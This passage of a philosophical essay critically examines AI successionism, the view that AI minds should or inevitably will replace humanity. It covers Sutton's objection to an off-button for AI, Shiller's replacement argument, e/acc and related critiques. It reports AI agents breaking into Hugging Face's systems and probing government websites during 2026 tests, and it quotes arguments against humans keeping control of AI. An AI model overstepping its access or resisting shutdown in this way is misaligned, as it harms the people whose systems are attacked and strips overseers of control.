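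Samuel writes that successionism is "not a fringe view", noting that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the invitation-only event, along with others from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But not everyone who attended agreed with the idea, as Carson showed, and we can't infer from a selected group how common the belief is elsewhere. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who opposes the idea, told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold it but that those who do have very influential positions. Samuel's observations are consistent with that.

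### Are AIs like children?

The most eminent of them is Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 2025. David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay that October, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Sutton told Price that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children. He asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off if the child did the wrong thing, and complained that people assume they should be able to control AI.

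Price then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He called us the most interesting part of the universe for now, but could imagine that changing. If we were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". Faggella made a similar point more rudely to the same newspaper, saying that the eternal home of all moral value would not be "opposable thumbs", according to Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

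Most parents would refuse to press Sutton's button because it would kill their child, who has a life of her own to lose. The comparison therefore holds only for an AI that has such a life too. Parents do want other kinds of control. They lock the medicine cabinet, and they would want the police to stop their grown son if he attacked the neighbours. Pausing a dangerous AI without doing it lasting harm is more like having the police stop the son than like killing a child.

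Children also don't displace their parents. A couple who have a baby expect to live alongside her for decades and eventually die of old age. AIs that wiped out humanity would be more like children who murder their parents to get their house. Hardly anyone would think the parents should accept that if the children were more interesting than them.

Being someone's child is also different from being better than them. A man who leaves his house to his daughter does not first check that she is wiser than he is, and the wisest girl in town has no claim to it. If AIs should inherit the world because they are our children, human children have at least as good a claim. If the reason is instead that AIs are better than us, it doesn't matter that we made them. Wiser and happier aliens would then be equally entitled to the Earth, and few people would hand it over to them.

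Sutton had earlier asked on social media why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. Superior ability can justify some kinds of authority. A patient lets a surgeon operate on him because she knows more about his heart than he does, but he can still refuse, and her skill gives her no right to his home. Price sees such views as a version of "might makes right". This is unfair to Sutton's remark about the best possible universe, which appeals to value rather than strength. But the universe has no goals of its own that we could be holding back, so replacing us could make things better only if it were better for someone.

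In Vox, Samuel makes a related point against the successionists, writing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". She is right that we don't have to justify our existence by its value to the universe. But a happy artificial mind would also be someone, and its life would be valuable to it. A successionist can therefore appeal to the good lives that future minds could have, without claiming that those lives matter to the universe.

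### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller bases his case on exactly this. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including being conscious and able to love and be happy.
2. They will be able to leave out many human failings, such as cruelty, disease and painful old age, so artificial lives could be much better than ours.
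3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would do more good if people used them to create and sustain artificial minds than if they used them to support humans.
4. If we can make life much better for future generations without giving up much ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually, without much cost to anyone alive.
6. Once such minds are possible, we should therefore bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

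Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues mainly for the fourth. He points out that we already accept the reverse principle, that we should not benefit ourselves a little by making future generations much worse off. Suppose a government burns all its coal and leaves behind a hotter, poorer world. A different energy policy would have changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so within a century or so different people would have been born. Those living in the hotter world can't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Yet most of us think the policy was wrong. Shiller infers that it was wrong because the government chose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. If so, it seems arbitrary to forbid choices that lower future well-being without also asking people to raise it.

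He adds that almost any important policy will do both good and harm in the distant future. If we had to avoid the harm but could give no weight to the good, we could hardly do anything.

The second point shows that future benefits count for something, but they might still count for less than harms. Burning the coal may also have been wrong for another reason. Perhaps we owe future people a decent start in life, with enough food, safety and freedom, but do not owe the world the happiest possible inhabitants. This duty would forbid the government to ruin the climate without requiring anyone to replace decent human lives with even better artificial ones. Shiller would have to show that our duty extends beyond providing a decent start.

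His conclusion is milder than it first sounds, because nobody would be killed, sterilised or required to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He accepts that a right to reproduce may protect anyone who wants ordinary children. He also leaves open whether replacement is an obligation, saying only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. AIs resemble children much more closely in this version of succession than in Sutton's, since nobody has to die to make room for them. But having one kind of child does not normally require people to give up having another, just as parents who have a daughter can still have a son.

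### Why not improve humans instead?

Some of Shiller's critics might say that our imperfections give life its depth, and that a mind that never struggled would have a worse life. Shiller agrees that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, but he doubts that evolution happened to give us the ideal amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly to make them enjoy solvency more later. If artificial minds need some imperfections, their designers could choose the most helpful ones.

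Another objection is that medicine could cure people of their failings. Shiller replies that it would probably be easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair one that evolved for other purposes. This may be true, but it isn't obvious, since designing an artificial mind would have many difficulties of its own. He also argues that even people with perfect lives would need food and living space, and that the same resources could support more artificial minds. So his case for extinction depends on the third premise, about limited resources, as well as on artificial lives being better.

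Shiller also considers whether we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve pandas. He thinks designers could produce more varied minds than human beings have ever been, and that an efficient artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature. In a footnote, though, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life and use the resources for artificial minds, because so many wild animals suffer. This undermines his point about returning land to nature and puts him even further from MacCormack, who wants humans to die out so that other animals can live.

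Shiller invites readers who find the conclusion absurd to treat his paper as an argument against one of its assumptions. He suggests three that a sceptic might reject: that people could create artificial minds and know that they had, that other beings could replace whatever is valuable in us, and that we owe much to future generations. He considers doubts about machine consciousness very reasonable, but warns that anyone who relies on those doubts will have no answer if scientists ever resolve them.

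### A worked example

An invented example shows how the choice between keeping and replacing humanity can depend on how we count welfare. Suppose 10 billion people are alive and each life has a welfare score, with zero for a life that contains nothing good or bad. If people choose Keep, they go on having children, 10 billion more people live later, and everyone has a welfare of 50. If they choose Replace, they stop having children and spend their resources on artificial minds. The welfare of the people alive now is then only 30 each, but 100 billion artificial minds follow them, at 60 each.

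| | People alive now | Those who come later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 billion at 50 = 500 billion | 10 billion people at 50 = 500 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Replace | 10 billion at 30 = 300 billion | 100 billion minds at 60 = 6,000 billion | 6,300 billion |

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare overall, whoever has it. By this measure, Replace is more than six times as good as Keep. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. In this example, nobody who comes later exists in both outcomes, so only the people alive now count. Keep is therefore better, by 500 billion to 300 billion.

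Now suppose the artificial minds may feel nothing, so that their lives would add nothing to the total. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, the expected total for Replace is 300 + 6,000*p* billion, which exceeds 1,000 billion whenever *p* is greater than 700/6,000, or about 12 per cent. A supporter of the total view who maximises expected welfare would therefore choose Replace even if there were an 85 per cent chance that it would leave nobody who could feel anything. Many people would refuse to gamble the whole future of conscious life in this way, which is a reason to doubt that we should simply maximise expected welfare. The 12 per cent threshold also applies only if the worst possible outcome is minds without feelings. If the bad outcome were instead 100 billion miserable minds at −60 each, the probability of the good outcome would have to exceed about 56 per cent.

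Replace wins mainly because there are so many artificial minds. If there were only 10 billion, also at 60 each, Replace would total 900 billion and Keep would be better, because the gain to later generations would not make up for the loss to people alive now. But 100 billion artificial minds with a welfare of only 8 each would bring Replace to 1,100 billion, enough to beat Keep. So on the total view, we should let far *worse* lives replace ours if there are enough of them. Derek Parfit called a more general version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. It is awkward for anyone who adopted the total view to argue that better minds should succeed us.

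Shiller does not commit to the total view, and he requires that the loss to us be comparatively low. Whether the example meets this condition depends on what we compare the loss with. Relative to Keep, people alive now lose 200 billion and those who come later gain 5,500 billion. The loss is small beside that gain, but each person alive loses two-fifths of her welfare.

The result also depends on giving a stranger's welfare as much weight as that of someone close to us. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) suggests that agents should weight each being's welfare by how closely that being is connected to them. An egoist gives full weight to himself and none to anyone else, a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, and Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between. Someone who gives full weight to every human and a smaller weight *c* to every artificial mind will prefer Replace only if 300 +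 6,000*c* is greater than 1,000, which again requires *c* to be above about 12 per cent.

That calculation favours humans more than Hendrycks's theory would. He measures connection by how much of an agent's distinctive pattern, such as its memories and relationships, another being carries. By that measure, a woman might be more closely connected to an AI that had worked with her for thirty years than to a human stranger on another continent. So his weights may explain why people care about particular companions, but they are a poor defence of humanity as a whole, because they would let her discount most other people.

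### Adding minds without removing people

Besides Keep and Replace, people could have human children and create artificial minds as well. If the people in the example did this without lowering anyone's welfare, the total would be 500 billion for people alive now, 500 billion for later people and 6,000 billion for the artificial minds. The sum of 7,000 billion beats Replace on the total view, and the people alive now do as well as they would under Keep. Even if the welfare of people alive now fell to 30, as it does in Replace, the total would be 6,800 billion. Faggella's image of the flame suggests the same option, since someone can light a second torch without putting out the first.

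Shiller would reply that this ignores the third premise. If resources are limited, whatever supports a human could support an artificial mind instead. The example implies that each later human uses resources that could support ten artificial minds, and so adds 50 to the total but prevents those minds from adding 600. On the total view, having even one human child would then waste resources.

But the two populations may not have to compete so directly. Artificial minds would need energy and metals but no farmland or drinking water, and Moravec imagined robots working in factories in the asteroid belt. If most of them lived where people can't, removing humans would free up very little that the minds could use.

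Even if every human did take up room that ten artificial minds could use, people could give nine-tenths of the later resources to the artificial minds and keep the rest for a billion humans, about as many as were alive in 1800. If everything else stayed as in Replace, the total would be 300 + 50 + 5,400, or 5,750 billion. That is only 9 per cent less than in Replace, and humanity would survive. Shiller says that his proposal could allow a "token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. Someone who gives the survival of humanity any weight of its own could reasonably accept a somewhat larger loss than that to keep a billion.

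Some reasons for creating artificial minds don't involve getting rid of people. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. A couple could value this and also want grandchildren. Artificial successors could also be a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, but suggest that if climate change or an incurable virus brought us to the brink of extinction, it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve and hand down this value. Creating successors would then save something we were about to lose anyway, but that gives us no reason to cause the loss.

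Sharing the world with artificial minds would be hard. A human child takes almost twenty years to grow up, whereas a computer could copy an artificial mind very quickly. If humans and artificial minds both had an unlimited right to reproduce, humans would soon be a tiny minority with a shrinking share of everything. They would need an agreement that limited copying or guaranteed them a share, and some reason to expect the artificial minds to keep it. Hendrycks hopes to give AIs a reason to keep it by having them build up long shared histories with particular people, so that an AI would lose part of itself if those people came to harm. Nobody has shown that this would work, and it would do less for people who had no history with an AI.

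The artificial minds would have their own reasons to want such an agreement. If being better entitled them to our place, it would also entitle still better minds to theirs. On the total view, a population with a welfare of 60 should be replaced by an equally large one at 70 whenever the gain outweighs the losses from making the change. Hendrycks observes that an AI that accepted utilitarianism would regard its own existence as "entirely interchangeable". Minds that wanted to go on living would be safer if everyone agreed that beings may keep their place even when someone better could fill it.

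## If replacement is inevitable, should we accept it?

Successionists can argue that artificial minds will take over whatever anyone does, so people should accept it. This argument doesn't require showing that such minds would be better than ours. Richard Sutton makes it alongside his comparison of AIs to children. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) summarised Sutton's 2023 talk "AI Succession" in his newsletter, *Import AI 340*. Sutton expected machines to surpass us and succeed us as the main force behind progress. He also thought we could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for our species if we managed the transition carefully, so he was predicting obsolescence but not necessarily extinction.

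### Sutton's four steps

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave his reasons for thinking succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to create superintelligence.
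4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AIs or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI. If it passes to augmented humans, humanity's own descendants will be in charge, and people may never have to make way for machines. Sutton gives no date, but he thinks superintelligent agents will take several decades to build, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report on a lecture he gave at the National University of Singapore.

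### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationists (e/acc), a movement of technologists who want AI to advance as fast as possible, appeal to physics instead. Many supporters only want better technology for people, but in the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) claim that the universe favours matter that captures more and more energy, and they want to speed this process up. (Jezos is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google.) *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay, quotes their aim of following the "will of the universe".

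They take the physics from Jeremy England, who studies how life could have begun. If sunlight or another source keeps pushing energy into a collection of particles, the particles may arrange themselves into structures that absorb the energy well and release it as heat. England calls this dissipative adaptation. PPEH's *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, published by the University of Pennsylvania, traces his idea to Ilya Prigogine, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for his work on order in systems far from equilibrium.

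The mathematics behind it concerns changes that are hard to undo. Suppose a change releases an amount of heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, and let *k* be Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In a simple case:

*P*(change) / *P*(exact reversal) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. Particles that have absorbed energy and released it as heat therefore rarely go back to how they were.

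Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy, which is roughly disorder. But the formula only compares a change with its reversal. It explains why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself, but it can't be used to predict whether an egg will break or hatch. Producing entropy quickly also doesn't require intelligence. An exploding car turns its petrol into heat much faster than one being driven to work.

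A reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England himself warned that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", because the reality is more complicated. PPEH mentions two experiments, published in 2017, that supported his hypothesis, but both were computer simulations of fairly simple systems, very different from markets or superintelligence.

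Even if the tendency were proven, it would not show that the universe wants anything. Every possible future obeys the laws of thermodynamics, including one in which governments ban advanced AI, so those laws give people no reason to choose one future over another. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* also quotes e/acc's founders as saying that nobody need worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. This is only a guess, since England's mathematics doesn't cover consciousness. If it is wrong, the process they want to speed up could end with unconscious machines, for which nothing is good or bad.

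### From prediction to approval

In the lecture abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) goes from forecast to endorsement in a single sentence, writing that people can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" bravely and proudly.

Something can be certain to happen and still be bad. A woman with an incurable illness will die of it, and her death will still be a loss. Her doctors may still be able to give her ten more years, control her pain and let her spend her last months at home. Similarly, people might be able to delay a succession they couldn't prevent, or influence which machines took over and how those machines treated everyone else. Sutton's remark about managing the transition carefully implies that they could. Delay might also do harm, since people could die of diseases that more advanced AI would have cured. But anyone who raises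 this objection is comparing outcomes, which is a better way to decide than asking what is inevitable.

Inevitability sometimes gives people a reason to stop resisting. If a river is certain to flood, a farmer should move his cattle rather than waste money on a wall that can't hold the water back. He accepts the flood by no longer fighting it, but he has no reason to celebrate it or open the sluices early. Sutton asks people to celebrate succession, and effective accelerationists want to hasten it, so both need an argument that the result will be good.

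Sutton offered Patel some reasons for optimism. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed entities. He says that people have until now made new intelligent beings by having children, without understanding how intelligence works, but that they are now designing AIs whose intelligence they do understand and which will be able to design others. He thinks we should be proud of starting this transition. But a major transition can also be a disaster, as the asteroid was for the dinosaurs. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present situation is pretty bad, Patel replied that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton had already conceded that succession could have bad outcomes, although in Singapore the same year he called the outcome of AI development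 an "unalloyed good".

Sutton also warned Patel against feeling entitled, as if we were here first and should always have things our way. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop as one wants. But anyone who builds humanity's successors is also deciding the future for everyone else, and more drastically than someone who declines to build them. Sutton added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. A succession that will happen whether or not people agree to it seems unable to meet that condition.

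*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), identifies a related mistake. Successionists can plausibly say that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable. But they often also claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good, which is a much bolder claim. A wiser humanity might choose to hand over power after long reflection, but that would be little evidence that a handover caused by companies racing one another is good.

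### Can people stop it?

Sutton's case for inevitability depends heavily on people's failure to coordinate. He is right that nobody governs the world, but countries have still limited some technologies. In 1987 they agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. AI is harder to limit, because a company or country that kept developing it while others stopped could gain a great deal.

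Sutton also opposes the kind of coordination that would most obviously stop succession. He said in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and urged his audience to resist them. If central control over AI were impossible, they would have nothing to resist. Land's advice is in tension with his forecast in much the same way. Sutton could reply that attempts at control would fail and create authoritarian institutions along the way. That fear is reasonable and gives a reason not to try to stop succession, but it doesn't show that trying would be useless. Companies could also agree on limits through the decentralised cooperation he favours.

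Sutton's claim that the most intelligent beings will gain power is also less certain than he suggests. The most intelligent people rarely rule. A physicist can advise a president for years without taking his job, and an AI might similarly make its owners more powerful without gaining power itself. A much larger gap in intelligence could change this, as it did between humans and chimpanzees, but chimpanzees didn't design us or decide what we could own. Sutton discussed AI with Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas in Toronto in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that the speakers agreed that technological progress often looks inevitable, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter.

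The events of 2026 give some support to each side. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed government websites. The Associated Press reported that month that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Also in September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress,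 and global cooperation.

But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Reuters reported that it launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Associated Press reported that US President Donald Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies signed an accord on safety controls at about the same time, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

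The pauses show that companies can stop training when they want to. But OpenAI and Anthropic still intended to continue, and paused to make their systems safe enough to do so. Trump's refusal to slow down is poor evidence of inevitability, since he could have decided otherwise and the next president may. Preventing succession permanently would be much harder than pausing for a few weeks, because people would have to prevent it indefinitely, while those who want successors might need to succeed only once. Sutton may therefore be right that succession is likely in the long run. But his four steps don't make it certain, and if it were several centuries away, people would have little reason to stop resisting now.

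Convincing people that succession is inevitable can also help bring it about. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Suppose five companies would each stop if the other four did. If each believes the others are bound to carry on, all five will carry on, and each will take the others' behaviour as proof that it was right.

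### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves people of a painful conflict. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicts between a person's beliefs also cause discomfort, so an idea that resolves them can spread whether or not it is true.

AI developers have many such conflicts. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more capable, and they want to think of themselves as good people. They may also grieve that human skill and achievement could stop mattering. They dread extinction and don't want to end up on the losing side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries to associate technological progress with better lives. If AIs are our rightful heirs, however, the developer becomes a hero and the future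 looks bright. Kulveit says people assemble this story from older ideas, such as contempt for human cruelty, the fight against prejudice and faith in the march of history. He adds that AIs may now spread softer versions of it when they talk to users about partnership or cosmic evolution.

This is a plausible account of why some people find successionism attractive, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. He expects the conflict to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI. Even if successionism were most common among them, Sutton could say that they understand AI better than other people.

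A correct explanation of why people believe in successionism would not refute it. A man who believes his wife loves him because he couldn't bear to think otherwise may still be right. Kulveit accepts this. He says he considers successionism false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of its truth for most of the essay and puts his counter-arguments in an appendix. His account can still weaken an appeal to authority. If AI developers would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, some eminent developers' belief in it is not much evidence in its favour.

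The same reasoning applies to their opponents. One reader complained that Kulveit had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about "AI safety". People who warn of catastrophe can also see themselves as heroes, and some make a living from their warnings. China Daily (2025) quotes Sutton as saying that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" stoke the fear of AI. Kulveit told his critic that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism. He also said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, people's doubts about successionism after hearing such an explanation are not evidence that it is false.

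*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the premises behind opinions on AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the speakers disagreed mainly because they had different forecasts and beliefs about causes. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, reach opposite conclusions about the danger, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Better evidence could in principle bring them closer together. It would do much less to persuade the researcher at Faggella's symposium who didn't mind if no humans survived, because he and his critics disagree about what is worth saving.

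## Could we know whether our successors' lives would be worth having?

Dan Faggella would hand the future only to minds that are conscious and can do more for conscious life than people can. Applying this test before a handover would require knowing what those minds would be like. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, thinks nobody can know this about the successors most different from us until they exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we already know enough to say that nearly all possible successors would make the future worthless. Either conclusion would be a problem for successionists, even if minds much better than ours are possible.

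### Leaving the human system

Transhumanists expect technology to improve people, while their opponents expect it to degrade them. Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), objects that both sides picture our successors as a version of us. He wants a definition of "posthuman" that assumes nothing about what posthumans would be like or whether they would be better.

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) had already based such a definition on how people and their technology depend on each other. Cities and financial markets would stop working without people to run them. People need a system of numerals to calculate with very large numbers, and many adults can digest milk only because their ancestors kept cattle. Roden calls this arrangement of people, tools, languages and institutions the Wide Human. Anything that depends on it and contributes to it counts as a wide human, including farm animals,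 mobile phones and toothbrushes.

Disconnection happens when technical changes allow something that came out of this system to live and reproduce outside it. A posthuman is a being that has disconnected, or a descendant of one. Descent need not be biological, so it covers children with edited genes, uploaded minds and AIs that other AIs designed. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes disconnection in terms of independent agency. A robot remains a wide human as long as it depends on its human-related functions to exist. A warehouse robot, for example, is a wide human if its owners would scrap it when it stopped moving parcels. Present AI systems have not disconnected, because people build and repair their computers and supply the electricity.

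Suppose a company sends robots to mine an asteroid, and they learn to make spare parts, and then whole new robots, from what they dig up. The company goes bankrupt and nobody switches the robots off. If they keep digging and copying themselves, they have disconnected, even if they are stupid and feel nothing. We can therefore infer from disconnection that a being can do without us, but not that its life is worth having.

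If humans had an essence, people could judge each kind of posthuman by what it had lost. Someone who thought humans were by nature moral persons, for example, could say that beings without moral personhood had lost their special moral standing. Roden rejects this shortcut because scientists explain how new forms of life arise through interactions among particular things, without appealing to essences.

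He also describes minds that would be hard to judge by any human standard. Some might think and communicate without anything like sentences, and so have no beliefs or desires we can put into words. A swarm of processors spread over many bodies might have experiences that belong to no self. Such a mind might have no sense of "a life that might go better or worse for it". We usually ask whether a life is going well *for the person living it*, and it is unclear what we could ask instead about the swarm.

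Roden doesn't think posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. The technology that produced them might also produce intermediaries who could think like both humans and posthumans and explain each to the other. But he expects that nobody could predict the result of the first disconnection from its starting conditions. People would have to let the process run to find out, and only then could they predict similar cases.

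### Neither a ban nor a welcome

On Roden's view, we can't assess posthumans before they exist, but it would be irresponsible to ignore what they would be like, since our technology might produce them. He concludes that we have an interest in helping posthumans to emerge, or in becoming posthuman ourselves, because only then could anyone judge them.

Some people would invoke the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those whose activities might cause serious harm. Roden answers that a strict version, which forbids anything with uncertain long-term effects, would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give it up. A milder version requires reasonable evidence of possible harm before anyone intervenes, and he thinks this evidence will appear only when disconnection is close. Nineteenth-century forecasters could not have guessed that George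 Boole and Gottlob Frege's abstract logic would lead to computer programming, and he sees no reason to think we can predict any better. A review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews draws the worrying conclusion that people may not notice disconnection until after it has happened.

The same ignorance counts against welcoming our successors with confidence. Faggella says AI might create kinds of bliss that we could never imagine, but if we can't imagine them, we can't know that a particular machine would have them. Roden ends hopefully, writing that an apparent moral danger could be "an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being". The reviewer finds this optimism somewhat surprising. Roden's premises don't seem to support it, since ignorance gives no more reason for hope than for fear.

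Wanting to judge posthumans is also a poor reason to create them, just as wanting to know whether a mushroom is poisonous is a poor reason to eat it. Roden claims only that making posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution, but that claim depends on whether people could still do anything about a bad result.

A ban does not have to depend on predicting what posthumans would be like. Disconnection requires the ability to function and reproduce without us, and engineers can test machines for that. A government could forbid building machines that maintain and copy themselves without human help, and permit everything else. Roden would say that the warning from such tests might come very late, but it could still come in time if the people who received it were willing to stop.

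### What if one part of value goes missing?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whoever shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail, including the standards by which people revise their values. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he couldn't follow. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if someone who wants it works to create it.

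Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with all our other values but no dislike of repetition might identify the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Some people reply that any intelligent mind would need boredom, because it would never learn without trying new things. Yudkowsky answers that learning requires only limited novelty. A tourist with a month in a small town might try ten restaurants in the first ten days, then eat at the best one every night. A machine that cared only about results would do the same on a cosmic scale, exploring until further search was no longer useful and then repeating the best thing it had found for ever. People want variety for its own sake, which he thinks is an accident of how we evolved.

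He gives two other examples. A mind that valued the feeling of friendship or discovery, but didn't care whether it had friends or had discovered anything, would spend eternity deluded. A mind that valued discovery but not experience would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

Whether leaving out one value could make a future worthless depends on how values combine. A future that scores 1 for consciousness, 1 for happiness and 0 for novelty is worth two-thirds if we average the scores, but nothing if we multiply them. Yudkowsky concedes that some losses would not destroy all value, but he treats the loss of boredom as one that would. Consciousness does seem to work like a multiplier, since happiness requires someone to feel it, but novelty does not. A man with severe amnesia might hear the same song every afternoon and love it each time as if it were new. His life lacks a great deal,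 but those afternoons are not worthless. A universe filled with them would lose most of its potential value, but it would still be far better than a universe of paperclips.

In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky himself suggests a shorter list of what matters most: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He says that if an alien species had independently evolved just these, "we might even want to be friends". If he is right, a successor could differ from us in most respects and still be worth having, and people would at least know what to look for.

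The fragility argument also weakens the case for human control. People disagree about religion, pleasure, freedom and what we owe to animals. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, each of us has reason to fear most other humans as well as machines. If only large differences matter, some machines might have values close enough to ours. Yudkowsky can reply that almost all humans share sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and that a randomly chosen machine would not. That is plausible, but developers don't choose machines at random.

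*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, defends a milder position. It accepts that, without serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of their potential value. But a narrow target can be easy to hit if someone aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. So the rarity of good futures among all possible ones matters less than whether our successors would try to bring one about.

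### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described how a world full of minds might lose them all without anybody intending it. He called the result "a Disneyland without children", a society with astonishing wealth and technology but nobody there to benefit.

Competition could produce such a society. Suppose people have copied their minds onto computers and compete for work. A firm finds it cheaper to buy a standard arithmetic program than to have an uploaded accountant do sums in her head. It then buys programs for language, planning and negotiation, connects them, and no longer needs the accountant. If every firm does the same, the economy might grow richer and more inventive until nobody remained to enjoy it. In this story unconscious minds win because they are cheaper, whereas effective accelerationists guess that they would lose out to conscious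 ones.

The story assumes that the programs would not be conscious, either separately or together, but they might be. Bostrom's broader point in *The Future of Human Evolution* does not depend on that assumption. He argues that even if evolution almost inevitably leads from simple replicators to intelligent life, this is no strong reason to expect the good trend to continue. Even if consciousness was an efficient way to make animals intelligent, it may not be an efficient way to make machines intelligent.

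Roden discusses a similar world from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too quickly for any conscious person to keep up and grind inhabited planets into more productive material. He observes that Stross, as the novelist, can decide that this world is dreadful. People facing a real one would have to find out whether the agents felt anything.

Lavazza and Vilaça, who proposed AI as a successor of last resort, were willing to consider unconscious systems for the role. One could argue that knowledge and achievement are worth having even if nobody experiences them. But if a machine proved a great theorem in a universe where nobody would ever understand it, the proof would be like a library that no one can enter. Faggella and Shiller could not accept an unconscious successor in any case, because they justify replacement by the good experiences it would bring.

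### Can anyone tell whether a machine is conscious?

Researchers disagree about whether machines can be conscious and what evidence would show it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls the question "deeply contested" and does not try to settle it. The researchers he cites include the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Anil Seth, whose theories could give different answers about the same machine.

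Chalmers thinks that a system organised like a brain would have the same experiences as the brain, whatever it was made of. His argument resembles Moravec's story of a patient whose brain a surgeon gradually replaces. If her experiences faded during the operation, she would still insist that everything looked and felt normal. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind. A sceptic can answer that the new parts would make her say this whether or not she felt anything, because they do the same job as the old ones.

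Tononi holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On his theory, an ordinary digital computer would feel almost nothing even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. Seth suspects that consciousness is closely connected to being alive, in which case a computer that did everything a person can do might still have no experiences.

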